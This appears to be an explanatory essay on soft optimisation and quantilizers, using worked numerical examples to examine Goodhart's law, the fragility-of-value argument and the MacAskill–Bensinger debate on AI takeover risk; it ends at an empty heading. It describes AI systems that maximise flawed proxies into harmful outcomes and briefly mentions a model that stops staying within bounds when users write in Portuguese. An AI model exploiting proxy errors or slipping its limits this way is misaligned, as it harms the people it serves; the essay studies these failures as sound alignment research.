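# Soft optimisation and the size of the value target

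## Proxy goals and degrees of optimisation

Jeremy Gillen published "Soft optimization makes the value target bigger" on the discussion forum LessWrong in January 2023. The title is also the post's main claim. Gillen wrote it during SERI MATS, a training programme for new researchers in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want), where the alignment researcher John Wentworth was Gillen's mentor.

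People tell an AI system what they want by writing rules, supplying examples or training it on a score. The result is a value specification, and it will contain mistakes. A system that searches for the highest possible score under the specification tends to find those mistakes. Gillen argues that a system that searches less hard can do acceptably well with specifications that would lead a system that searches harder to bad results. The value target is the set of specifications that are good enough for a given kind of system. Gillen's claim is therefore that the target is larger for a system that searches less hard, because it can tolerate more error in the specification, even though human values stay the same. Gillen proposes setting the amount of search according to how reliable the specification is.

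### A factory with a target in tons

Soviet planners set output targets for many factories by weight. Steelworks then rolled sheet that was too heavy, because orders for thin sheet put the target at risk. Nikita Khrushchev cited the heavy chandeliers that the same system produced. A lamp factory with a weight target is enough to introduce the terms.

The manager has to choose a plan for the next quarter. A plan here is a whole course of action; much of the literature uses the term "policy", meaning a rule that fixes what to do in every situation. The true value of a plan, V, is how good it is as judged by the people the factory serves, the households that will hang the lamps. Planners in a ministry cannot observe V when they set the target, so they use an imperfect score, the proxy U, which in this example is weight. The base distribution, γ, is a probability distribution over ordinary plans,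 such as those managers drew up before anyone set a target in tons.

Suppose that γ contains eight equally likely plans for a lamp factory, with proxy scores from 1 to 8 based on the weight of lamps shipped. For the first seven, true value equals the proxy score, because shipping more weight also means shipping more lamps. The eighth plan reaches its weight by making lamps so thick that they fall out of the ceiling, so its true value is 0. If a plan is drawn at random, the proxy score equals the true value seven times in eight. Hard optimisation means always choosing the plan with the highest proxy score, so a manager who does this always gets the worthless lamps.

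### Goodhart's law

The general pattern is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the original wording, which says that a regularity in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *On the strength of goodhart's law*, by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, uses the more familiar version: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Taken literally, the familiar version is too strong. The factory's output improves as the manager moves from plan 1 to plan 7, and only the last step does damage. Majka and colleagues point to formal work that tries to distinguish when optimising a proxy helps the intended goal from when it does harm.

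Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They sort these effects into four variants, which Garrabrant had earlier illustrated with basketball examples in *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017). In the regressional variant, selecting for a high proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. For example, height correlates with basketball skill, but a random seven-footer would probably play worse than the best player, who is 6′3″. In the extremal variant, very high proxy values occur in circumstances unlike those in which people observed the relationship. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk. In the causal variant, someone raises the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal, like a person who takes up basketball in the hope of growing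 taller. In the adversarial variant, another agent with different goals exploits the choice of proxy, as aspiring professional players do if they lie about their height.

Gillen's argument relies on the regressional and extremal variants. Both can arise just from choosing among options by their scores, even if no one interferes with what causes the scores or tries to game them.

In the simple model of the regressional variant, a plan's proxy score U is its true value V plus noise that follows a bell curve. A plan with a high score probably has a high true value, but its noise was probably also favourable. If true value and noise both average zero and have the same spread, a plan's expected true value is half its score. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect the most fundamental, since any inexact measure produces it. It is also the mildest. A plan that scores 6 has an expected true value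 of only 3, but that is still better than the 2 expected from a plan that scores 4. Garrabrant concludes that someone who faces only this variant should still take the option with the highest proxy score. A softer search here would lower the expected true value without any benefit.

The extremal variant is the one that can make restraint worthwhile. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two routes to it. A measure may be a simplification that fits only the observed range, as a straight line fits a short stretch of a curve. Or the relationship between the measure and the goal may change beyond some boundary. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds what it can withstand, so a reading near its limit no longer predicts damage to buildings in the usual way. The eighth factory plan is an example of this second route. Garrabrant adds that extreme scores are rare among naturally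 occurring cases, so they can coincide with very low true value and barely affect the overall correlation, which makes such failures hard to foresee. If one plan in a thousand were ruinous, instead of one in eight, the record of ordinary quarters would hardly show it.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects to the fourfold division, arguing that the regressional variant does not seem to be what the original law was about and that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be of much use. The historical point is fair. Manheim and Garrabrant concede that their categories do not match the original discussions, and Garrabrant regards the adversarial mechanism as the main one behind the law as Goodhart meant it. But the regressional effect follows from the arithmetic of noisy scores, whatever it is called, and the case for soft optimisation requires only that the effect exists.

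### Measuring how hard a system searches

Optimisation comes in degrees. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, a regulator sets a threshold and permits only states of the world whose proxy score reaches it. Raising the threshold increases the pressure on the proxy without changing the proxy itself. A manager who rejects only plans scoring below 3 points applies little pressure, while one who rejects every plan below 8 applies as much as the eight plans allow.

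The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a unit for this in *Optimization* (2008). The calculation starts from the outcome that a process achieved. Count all the possible outcomes that are at least as good as that one, by the process's own ranking, and divide by the number of all possible outcomes. The resulting fraction is the chance that a random pick would have done equally well. The negative logarithm of the fraction, to base 2, is the optimisation power in bits:

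bits = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one achieved ÷ all outcomes)

If some outcomes are more likely than others to begin with, probabilities replace the counts.

Choosing the best of the eight factory plans is a 1-in-8 result, which takes −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits. Each bit halves the field, from eight plans to four, then two, then one. Two plans are at least as good as the one that scores 7 (itself and plan 8), so choosing it takes 2 bits. Choosing the plan that scores 5 takes 1 bit, and choosing the lowest-scoring plan takes none. A one-in-a-million result takes about 20 bits, because twenty halvings reduce 1,048,576 options to one. Since the scale is logarithmic, a one-in-a-thousand result already takes about half as many.

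A system that has to act in advance chooses plans without being sure of their outcomes. In a companion post, *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky extends the measure to this case by considering how improbably good a plan's expected results are, compared with the space of all possible plans. This version fits the factory, with γ as the comparison and U as the ranking.

The number of bits depends on which ranking the formula uses. Choosing plan 8 is worth 3 bits when the plans are ranked by weight. If they are ranked by true value, plan 8 comes last, so all eight plans are at least as good and the same choice is worth 0 bits. A system can therefore optimise the proxy strongly without optimising what people wanted at all.

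The measured amount of optimisation depends just as much on the comparison class. *Optimization* gives the example of a Toyota Corolla, which contains about 10²⁹ atoms. Hardly any arrangements of those atoms would make a vehicle, so the car represents an enormous number of bits relative to all possible arrangements, but it could represent only one or two relative to the designs that professional car engineers might submit. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky notes that people judge difficulty in a similarly relative way, giving little credit to a solution that looks obvious to a human even though a chimpanzee might never find it. When γ describes human plans, the bits measure how unusual a choice is by human standards. Gillen suggests, while warning against relying on the comparison too much, that a system drawing from the best thousandth of human plans is roughly as capable as a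 one-in-a-thousand person.

Readers of the 2008 posts complained that the measure ignores time, computing power and the number of attempts, so an exhaustive search usually scores highest. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky responds by reserving the word "intelligence" for efficient optimisation and dividing the bits by the resources used. The omission does not matter for Goodhart's law, because the lamps from plan 8 are equally useless whether a brilliant engineer thought of the plan or a clerk found it by going through a list. Yudkowsky admits that nobody can calculate exact figures outside small, formal problems, and treats the measure as an ideal for other methods to approximate.

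### The simplest soft optimiser

Soft optimisation, sometimes called mild optimisation, means choosing plans that score well on the proxy while limiting the strength of the selection. The simplest such rule is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor devised as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment. The rule ranks the plans in the base distribution γ by the proxy, keeps the best fraction q, and draws one of those at random, with the relative probabilities they had in γ. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) suggests weighting γ by how likely a human is to take each action. The resulting system is a compromise between a human and a maximiser. The proxy steers it towards useful results, and γ keeps it near strategies that people might use.

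At q = 1 nothing drops out and the system simply imitates the base distribution, a case that Carey (2019), in *when to use quantilization*, counts as a quantilizer of its own. As q shrinks the rule approaches hard optimisation. For the lamp factory the results are these:

| Fraction kept, q | Bits at the cut-off | Plans in the draw | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
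| 1 | 0 | 1 to 8 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 5 to 8 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| 1/4 | 2 | 7 and 8 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| 1/8 | 3 | 8 only | 8 | 0 |

The average proxy score rises with each row of the table. The average true value rises with the first bit of selection, returns to its starting value with the second, and falls to zero with the third. Even a draw from the best half is unsafe, because it picks plan 8 one time in four, twice as often as a draw from all eight plans.

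These numbers are invented, and they put the proxy's only error in the top-ranked plan, which hard optimisation always picks. If the eighth plan were really worth 8 points, hard optimisation would earn all 8 and a draw from the best half only 6.5 on average, so restraint would lose 1.5 points for no benefit. Garrabrant accordingly recommends quantilization against the extremal variant but not the regressional one. The proxy scores are the same in both versions of the factory, so nobody could pick the right q from the scores alone. Choosing q takes some knowledge of how wrong the proxy is. The rule also needs a sensible base distribution to draw from, as MIRI acknowledges. If half of the managers' ordinary plans already relied on overweight lamps, the best half by weight might consist entirely of such plans.

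## What a value target is and how its size can be measured

Gillen uses the phrase "value target" only in the title of *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*. He comes closest to explaining it when he writes that limiting optimisation "allows us to imperfectly specify the utility function". A utility function assigns each plan or outcome a number for how good it is. Anyone who wants to test the title's claim therefore has to define the phrase, and "target" could mean two different things.

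### Outcomes and specifications

An AI system aims at outcomes, while its builders aim at specifications, meaning they try to write down or train in goals that will lead the system to good results. Soft optimisation changes where the system aims. A quantilizer that keeps the best tenth of plans may choose any of them, while a maximiser always chooses the same one. The wider spread of outcomes is not an advantage in itself, because the additional outcomes could be worse.

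Gillen's claim is about the builders' aim, but research on the long-term future also describes outcomes as a target. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* asks whether near-best futures are a big target that society would hit in many different circumstances without deliberately aiming, or a narrow one that it might still home in on. The answer depends on what makes a future good, so the choice of search method can't change it.

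Gillen expects soft optimisation to help with two kinds of specification. One is an imperfect statement of what people value. The other covers a single task, such as running an experiment or solving a mathematics problem, and leaves the system uncertain about everything unrelated to it. Gillen argues that with a soft optimiser, nobody would need to think of every possible terrible outcome and provide data about how bad it is.

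### A definition

The title makes sense on the following reading. Fix the true value V, the base distribution γ and a level *a* of true value that people would accept. For a quantilizer that keeps the best fraction q, the value target T(q) is the set of proxies that give an acceptable result on average:

T(q) = {U : E[V(plan)] ≥ a, for a random plan from the best fraction q of γ, ranked by U}

Here E[…] means the expected value. Hard optimisation has the smallest possible q. In these terms, Gillen's claim is about how T(q) changes as q rises from that minimum.

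Whether a proxy belongs to T(q) depends only on which plans it places in the best fraction q. Planners can weigh lamps in tons or kilograms, since both scores put the plans in the same order. At q = 10%, changing a proxy's order within the top tenth doesn't affect whether it belongs. That order does matter for a maximiser, because its result depends entirely on which plan the proxy ranks first.

Gillen's mathematics also includes a set of utility functions, but that set contains the candidates for the true value that remain possible given a known proxy and its reliability, while T(q) contains proxies for a given true value, V. A system could compute Gillen's set without knowing V, but computing T(q) requires V, so T(q) is a tool for examining the claim in examples where the true values are stipulated.

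### A thousand plans with one exploit

Suppose γ contains 1,000 equally likely plans. For 999 of them, the proxy equals the true value, and these values are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The remaining plan is an exploit with the highest proxy score, just above 1, but a true value of −d. The exploit ranks first because selecting by a score favours whatever the score overrates. The gap in value between the worst and best ordinary plans is 1, so d = 20 means harm twenty times that gap.

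With d = 20, a maximiser picks the exploit and gets −20. A 1% quantilizer draws at random from ten plans, the exploit and the nine best ordinary ones. Those nine average 0.996, so the expected true value is (9 × 0.996 − 20) ÷ 10, or about −1.1. At q = 10%, it draws from the exploit and 99 ordinary plans that average 0.951, so the expected value is (99 × 0.951 − 20) ÷ 100, or about 0.74. The last column of the table shows the largest d for which the expected value is still at least 0.6, the level treated as acceptable here.

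| Fraction kept, q | Bits at the cut-off | Expected true value if d = 20 | Largest tolerable d if 0.6 is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (maximiser) | 10.0 | −20 | none |
| 1% | 6.6 | −1.1 | 3 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.74 | 34 |
| 20% | 2.3 | 0.80 | 59 |
| 40% | 1.3 | 0.75 | 79 |
| 80% | 0.3 | 0.57 | none |
| 100% | 0 | 0.48 | none |

As q increases, the target grows, then shrinks to nothing. The last column shows how much harm from the exploit the ordinary plans in the draw can offset with their combined surplus over 0.6. For a draw from 1,000q plans, that surplus is about 1,000q × (0.4 − q/2), less up to one point because the exploit takes an ordinary plan's place. Keeping more plans adds contributors to the surplus but lowers the average contribution. The total peaks at q = 40% and falls to zero at about 80%, where the ordinary plans average only 0.6. For any larger q the target is empty,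 since even a perfect proxy would give a result below 0.6.

The size of the target also depends heavily on the standard. The lower the standard, the larger the error that a suitable amount of softness can absorb. If people insist on 0.9, the largest tolerable d is about 4, at roughly q = 10%. If they insist on 0.8, it is 19, at about q = 20%. If the standard is 0.4, which ordinary plans already meet on average, even a random draw from all 1,000 plans can tolerate an exploit with d of almost 100.

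The definition judges by the average result, but other tests are possible. At q = 40% it accepts an exploit with d = 79, although one draw in 400 will do enormous harm. People who consider some results unacceptable at almost any odds would rather limit the chance of drawing the exploit. That chance is 1 in 10 at q = 1%, 1 in 100 at q = 10% and 1 in 1,000 at q = 100%. By this test more softness is always safer, so the loss of useful results has to be counted separately.

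### Which proxies to count

The table varies only the harm done by a single exploit. Increasing the number of exploits gives a similar pattern. If every exploit has a true value of −20 and scores above the ordinary plans, the target of a 1% quantilizer excludes any proxy with an exploit. The target includes proxies with one exploit at q = 10%, two at 20% and three at 40%.

Counting every possible proxy gives the opposite result. If every possible ranking of the 1,000 plans with d = 20 is equally likely, a maximiser succeeds when the top plan is worth at least 0.6, which happens in about 40% of rankings. A 10% quantilizer succeeds only when the top hundred plans average at least 0.6. A random hundred ordinary plans will average close to 0.5, so fewer than one ranking in 5,000 meets this condition. By this count hard optimisation has by far the bigger target, because almost all of the rankings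 are unrelated to true value, and one randomly chosen plan is much more likely to be worth 0.6 than a hundred are to average it.

T(q) does not contain every proxy that suits a maximiser. For example, a proxy might rank one excellent plan first and then all the others from worst to best. A maximiser would choose the excellent plan, but a 10% quantilizer would usually draw one of the worst.

In practice, people don't choose rankings at random; they write rules and train scores that roughly track what they want in familiar cases. The claim that softness enlarges the target needs to be restricted to specifications produced this way. The relevant measure is the probability that people's methods will produce a specification in T(q). Softness raises that probability if the proxy's likely errors are rare, large overestimates. It helps much less if the proxy misjudges ordinary plans. If the proxy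 is unrelated to true value, the expected result is about 0.5 for every q, so no amount of softness will raise it to 0.6.

### The argument that value is fragile

The size of the target matters because of a long-standing argument that it is tiny. Yudkowsky holds that human value is fragile, meaning that the loss of just one of several components would make the future worthless. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith recounts three of Yudkowsky's examples in an essay from the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. Without boredom, a civilisation might spend eternity replaying one highly optimised experience. Without contact with reality, people might live in machines that feed them pleasant illusions. Without consciousness, a world might flourish with nobody there to experience it. Yudkowsky sometimes extends the point to small changes in general, arguing that if someone began to mutate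 an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness, the value created by an AI following it would fall rapidly.

The argument has three premises:

1. Few specifications are right, because human values have many parts and a specification can go wrong in any of them.
2. A powerful system drives the world to the optimum of its specification.
3. The optimum of a slightly wrong specification is bad.

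It follows that almost any specification people might hand to a powerful system will lead to a bad result.

Soft optimisation challenges the second premise and is compatible with the other two. The proxy with d = 20 is wrong about only one plan in a thousand, but its optimum is terrible. A 10% quantilizer using the same proxy still has an expected result of 0.74, because it reaches the optimum only once in a hundred draws.

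Carlsmith traces the third premise to extremal Goodhart. Once extreme optimisation searches far beyond the region where two utility functions agree, a top score on the slightly wrong one gives no information about true value, so the best estimate of the result's true value is that of a random point in the larger space. Yudkowsky thinks a random arrangement of matter and energy is worth practically nothing. Carlsmith does not consider this argument airtight, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the agreement breaks down. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* also treats the harm as conditional, and discusses the conditions under which maximising a proxy such as a test score or a step count does damage. Where those conditions are absent, the third premise fails and hard optimisation gives good results.

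Moral theories illustrate this without numbers. Carlsmith quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who observes that most moral theories agree about everyday cases, such as giving to charity or stealing from the poor, because people developed them to fit the same intuitions. Taken to extremes, they recommend very different worlds. Utilitarianism might fill the universe with rats on heroin, and a religious morality might have everyone sing songs of praise for ever. Alexander compares the theories to train lines that share a stretch of track and then run to opposite ends of the map. A system that stayed within the cases where the theories agree could follow any of them and do acceptably well, so its value target would include them all. If it took one theory to its extreme, it would need exactly the right one.

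The same illustration raises the worry that the fragility argument applies too widely. It sets no lower limit on how different two sets of values must be, so it seems to apply to differences between people. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with endlessly repeated bliss or with experience machines, which are among the futures that Yudkowsky considers worthless. The economist Robin Hanson asks, relatedly, whether the values of future humans won't also differ from ours. Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) examines the version of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. In Hanson's paraphrase, knowing how natural selection or training shaped a mind reveals little about what it will want in other circumstances. Carlsmith thinks that plenty of humans would use great power far better than the argument implies.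 If so, small differences in values do not always lead to disaster, even under strong optimisation.

Carlsmith distinguishes several claims that are easy to confuse. One is that slightly different values lead to very different worlds under extreme optimisation. Another is that people would still disagree after ideal reflection. If the first is true and the second is false, humans could trust one another with great power but would still have reason to fear an AI with slightly different values. A third claim is that someone or something will optimise the future to an extreme. Carlsmith describes Yudkowsky's outlook as assuming this will happen unless civilisation is destroyed or very active coordination prevents it.

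Soft optimisation bears on the last of these claims. If builders can make capable systems that search less hard, value could be as fragile as Yudkowsky thinks without the fragility causing a disaster. But the builders of one soft optimiser do not control what others build. If someone else's maximiser shapes the future, its specification is the one that has to be right, and its target is no larger than before.

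### How far off is "slightly wrong"?

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the prospects for AI, gives another reason to question the fragility argument. As Carlsmith notes, Grace points out that Yudkowsky's examples involve very specific kinds of slight difference, each of which removes an entire component of human value. A specification learned from many examples might contain all of the components but get each a little wrong, and Grace doubts that every departure from what is truly good would mean losing everything.

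The usual reply is that "distance" means nothing until someone chooses how to measure it. Two descriptions of human values can look almost identical to a person and still be far apart in a neural network's representation of the world. Hardly anyone disputes that machine learning can produce useful notions of similarity, since image recognition depends on them. People disagree about whether those notions match human ones closely enough in the cases that matter, and whether anyone could check.

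In the example of the 1,000 plans, the choice of measure matters a great deal, even when everyone agrees on the true values. With d still at 20, the proxy from the table is wrong only about the exploit, by about 21. A noisy proxy might instead be wrong by 0.1 on every plan, too high on some and too low on others. The exploit proxy is almost five times closer to the true values by average error, which is about 0.021 per plan, but the noisy proxy is about 210 times closer by largest error.

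A maximiser's result depends on the proxy's largest error. If the proxy is never wrong by more than ε, it can overrate the plan it ranks first by at most ε and underrate the best plan by at most ε, so the maximiser loses at most 2ε compared with the best plan available. The maximiser gets at least 0.8 with the noisy proxy and −20 with the exploit proxy. Whether value is robust or fragile therefore depends on which of the two measures of distance is used.

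For a 10% quantilizer, the two proxies are about equally good. The expected true value is at least 0.75 with the noisy proxy and 0.74 with the exploit proxy, so both belong to T(10%), although only the noisy one suits a maximiser. For a soft optimiser, it can be enough that learned values are close to the true ones on average, provided that γ describes the plans it will choose from and q suits the size of the error. People can estimate an average error by checking a sample of ordinary plans, whereas to guarantee a limit on the largest error they would have to know about every plan, including those nobody has thought of. Grace's hope that learned values will come near enough is therefore easier to justify for a soft optimiser.

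### Small targets and good aim

In a review of the Yudkowsky and Soares book, the philosopher William MacAskill makes a different objection, that good goals can be a small part of all possible goals without being unlikely. Most directions in which a person could fire a gun would miss the target, but that is weak evidence about the chance of a hit when the person is aiming. Developers aim by choosing the training data, observing how a system behaves in many environments and correcting what they dislike.

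In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Rob Bensinger of MIRI accepts that alignment need not be perfect, but argues that current methods of aiming are poor. In Bensinger's account, the link between what developers train for and what a much smarter system ends up pursuing is complex. Developers also have little insight into the causes of bad behaviour, so they tend to apply shallow fixes that look convincing but fail under pressure. For example, a model carefully trained to stay within bounds may stop doing so when users write in Portuguese. A weak system that behaves well enough to keep its users is not aligned in the way a superintelligence would have to be.

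MacAskill replies in the same discussion that Bensinger has misread the review in several places. MacAskill considers the risk of an AI takeover serious, putting it at between 1% and 10%, but objects to the book's near-certainty of disaster. MacAskill asks how anyone can be so confident that only a global halt would make a meaningful difference if present work on alignment is merely insufficient.

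The definition of T(q) makes part of this disagreement more precise. Good behaviour by a system that searches mildly is evidence that its specification belongs to the target for mild search, but much weaker evidence about hard search. The same proxy, with d = 20, gives good results at q = 10%, negative results at q = 1% and disastrous results under maximisation. Bensinger's warning about weak systems therefore has force if their successors will optimise much harder, but less if developers keep the strength of selection within the range they have tested, because they have then observed the kind of search the system will perform.

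MacAskill is also right that the chance of hitting a target depends on the accuracy of the aim as well as the target's size. Suppose that developers cannot avoid leaving one exploit in the specification, and that its harm d is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 under their methods. If 0.6 is acceptable, the chance that the specification is good enough is zero for a maximiser, 3% for a quantilizer with q = 1%, 34% with q = 10% and 79% with q = 40%. With better methods that keep d below 10, a 1% quantilizer succeeds 30% of the time and a 10% quantilizer always does. With much worse methods that let d range up to 10,000, even a 40% quantilizer succeeds less than 1% of the time. Softness makes the most difference when developers' aim is fairly good but not good enough for a maximiser. Neither MacAskill nor Bensinger offers a measurement that would show whether present methods are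 in that range.

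## Why maximising a proxy selects its errors

In the example of the 1,000 plans, the plan with the proxy's one large error ranked first by assumption. Errors tend to gather at the top even without that assumption. A proxy can be right on average about every plan and still overstate the value of the plan with the highest score.

### The selection inequality

Write the score of a plan *a* as its true value plus an error:

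U(a) = V(a) + E(a)

Suppose that the proxy is unbiased, meaning that its errors average zero for any plan that someone names without seeing the scores. Let *m* be the plan with the highest score, which a maximiser picks, and let *b* be the plan with the highest true value. Then:

average U(m) ≥ average U(b) = average V(b) ≥ average V(m)

The first step holds because no plan scores higher than *m*. The second holds because *b* is picked by true value alone, so the errors in its score cancel on average. The third holds because no plan is truly better than *b*. Together, these steps show that *m*'s score is, on average, at least as high as its true value. The difference is the average error in *m*'s score, and it is above zero whenever errors can change which plan scores highest.

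Two plans are enough to produce the effect. Suppose both are worth 0, and the proxy scores each one +1 or −1 by a separate coin flip. The higher score is +1 three times in four and −1 one time in four, so it averages 0.5. Each plan's score is correct on average, but the winner's score is on average 0.5 too high.

### Errors that follow a bell curve

Suppose γ contains 1,000 plans whose errors are independent of their true values, and both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (roughly, a typical distance from the average) of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the highest score averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. Since true value and error have the same distribution, they contribute equally to that score on average,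 so the chosen plan's true value and error each average about 2.3.

Searching more plans raises both the value and the error of the best-scoring plan. The best-scoring of two plans is worth 0.4 on average and the best-scoring of a million is worth 3.4, and in both cases the average score is double the value.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect regressional, and a softer search makes the result worse. A random draw from the best 1% of the 1,000 plans is worth only 1.9 on average, and a draw from the best 10% is worth only 1.2.

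### Heavy and light tails

The result changes if very large errors are more common than under a bell curve. It depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly probability falls as values become more extreme.

If true value and error are both standard normal, a plan that scores 10 most likely has a true value of 5 and an error of 5. A true value of 0 with an error of 10 is about 70 billion times less likely. But if the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ for large x, an error above 10 has a chance of one in 1,000, while a true value above 5 still has a chance of only about one in 3.5 million. In that case, almost every plan that scores 10 has an ordinary true value and a huge error.

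A tail is heavy if it falls more slowly than any exponential curve, as 1/x³ does. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the strength of Goodhart's law depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, compared heavy and light tails and showed that a penalty for diverging from a base model does not fix heavy-tailed error.

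The main result for independent errors covers two cases. In the first, the error has a heavy tail that meets a mild regularity condition, and the tail of true value is lighter by more than a linear factor. As the score threshold rises, the expected true value of the plans above it returns to the average of all plans, so extreme selection gains nothing. In the second, the error's tail falls faster than every exponential and true value has no upper limit, so the expected true value of the selected plans rises without limit as the threshold does.

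Generalised normal distributions have density proportional to exp(−|x/s|^β), where s sets the width and β sets the shape of the tails. The normal distribution has β = 2, and smaller values give heavier tails. If true value and error both follow generalised normal distributions, expected true value stops rising with the score only if the error's β is at most 1 and smaller than the true value's β. The table takes true value to be standard normal and gives the error a standard deviation of 1.

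| Shape β of the error | Expected true value as the score grows |
|---|---|
| 2 | stays at half the score |
| 1.5 | keeps rising, roughly with the square root of the score |
| 1 | levels off at about 1.4 |
| 0.5 | rises at first, then falls back towards 0 |

If true value and error have the same distribution, each contributes half of the score on average, even when both tails are heavy. The effect of a heavy tail in the error therefore depends on how it compares with the tail of true value. If a few plans are enormously better than the rest, maximising the proxy can still find good plans despite a few enormous errors.

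One bad estimate can be enough to make restraint better than maximising. In the earlier example of 1,000 plans with normal errors, suppose that one plan's error has a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1. Its true value follows the same distribution as the others'.

| Rule for choosing a plan | Average true value, no faulty plan | Average true value, one faulty plan |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 2.3 | 1.6 |
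| Random draw from the best 1% | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Random draw from the best 10% | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The faulty plan ranks first about a third of the time, and when it does, it is worth about 0.1 on average. The 1% quantilizer does better than the maximiser because it rarely draws the faulty plan, even when that plan is among the top ten.

If the errors are independent of the true values, however, selecting for a high score cannot make the expected result worse than a random draw. For an error of any given size, a high score requires a true value above some threshold, and selecting for values above a threshold cannot lower the average. In this model, heavy-tailed errors can make the search useless but not harmful. Explaining a disaster requires errors that depend on the true values.

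### Errors that depend on true value

A proxy's errors may be larger on bad plans, because people choose a proxy that fits familiar plans, and the unfamiliar ones on which it fails may also be worse. Even an unbiased proxy can then lead to disaster. Suppose that two plans are each worth −20, and that the proxy overrates one by 40, underrates the other by 40, and correctly scores every ordinary plan between 0 and 1. The errors cancel, but a maximiser picks the overrated plan because its score of 20 is the highest.

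Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart’s law*, worked out two cases without assuming independence. In the first, true value and error are normal and may be correlated. If true value has variance a (the square of its standard deviation), the error has variance b and their covariance is c, the expected true value of plans scoring above a high threshold m is about:

m × (a + c) ÷ (a + b + 2c)

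As long as a is larger than b, this fraction is positive, and harder selection keeps raising true value even though the correlation between score and true value among the selected plans falls towards zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign form of Goodhart's law. Under the weak form, expected true value stays below some limit that is less than its maximum, and under the strong form it falls to its minimum.

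Their second case produces the strong form. True value averages 1 and cannot go below 0, and large errors are likely only for plans with low true value. With a shape parameter of 3 and a scale of 1 in their formula, plans that score above 20 have an expected true value of about 0.0025. In this construction, a lighter tail makes expected true value fall faster as the score rises, because an error of a given size requires a plan with a lower true value. Predicting how true value changes with the score therefore requires knowing which plans have the large errors, as well as how heavy the error's tail is.

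### Proxies that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a reason why large overestimates might coincide with low true value. Its model describes the world by several attributes that people care about, such as the quality and diversity of what a website recommends. True value increases with every attribute, but resources are limited, so at some point one attribute can grow only if another shrinks. The proxy covers only some of the attributes.

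If optimising such a proxy settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. To see why, suppose an omitted attribute were still above its minimum. The system could lower it slightly without changing the proxy score, then spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy counts. The score would rise, so the original state was not the optimum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity take more effort and money, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. Suppose those two start at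 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a true value of 16. As the system shifts resources towards the proxy, it can reach a state where all four are at 5 and true value is 20. If it continues until diversity and well-being are at 0, revenue and engagement quality are about 7.1 each and true value has fallen to 14.1. The proxy score rises throughout, from 2 to 10 to 14.1. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own simulation, true value also rises, levels off and then falls, and it eventually drops below its starting point whichever two attributes the proxy contains.

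They also show that maximising any incomplete proxy will eventually push true value below any given level if two conditions hold. Moving far enough in any direction must make the world either impossible or bad, a property they express using the mathematical notion of compactness, and some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

Neth accepts the general picture but argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the omitted attributes might be unable to fall very far. In Neth's example, two features, x and y, cannot go below 0, resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, true value is x + y, and the proxy is x alone. Maximising the proxy always gives x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. If both features start at 3, true value drops from 6 to 4.25. If both start at 2, it rises from 4 to 4.25, so the incomplete proxy does some good even though the condition holds. The condition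 is too strong because it excludes every measure of value with a lower limit, and a proxy can surely do damage even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth proposes a replacement called Actual Balance. It holds if some omitted feature is now above its minimum and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the current one. A university department that maximises its number of publications is an example, if no quantity of papers could make up for reducing their significance to nothing. When the condition holds, fully maximising the proxy leaves people worse off than they started. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, whereas compactness depends on how far apart their values are.

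Both results describe where optimisation ends but not where true value begins to fall, so they support stopping early without showing how early. Neth suggests "chill optimization", which means maximising the best proxy available, stopping when true value starts to drop, and then looking for a better proxy. As Neth acknowledges, this requires people to notice the drop, which is difficult if they needed a proxy because they could not measure true value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that changing the proxy regularly can also work, but their method requires people to know how much each attribute matters in the current state.

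### How much a safe specification must contain

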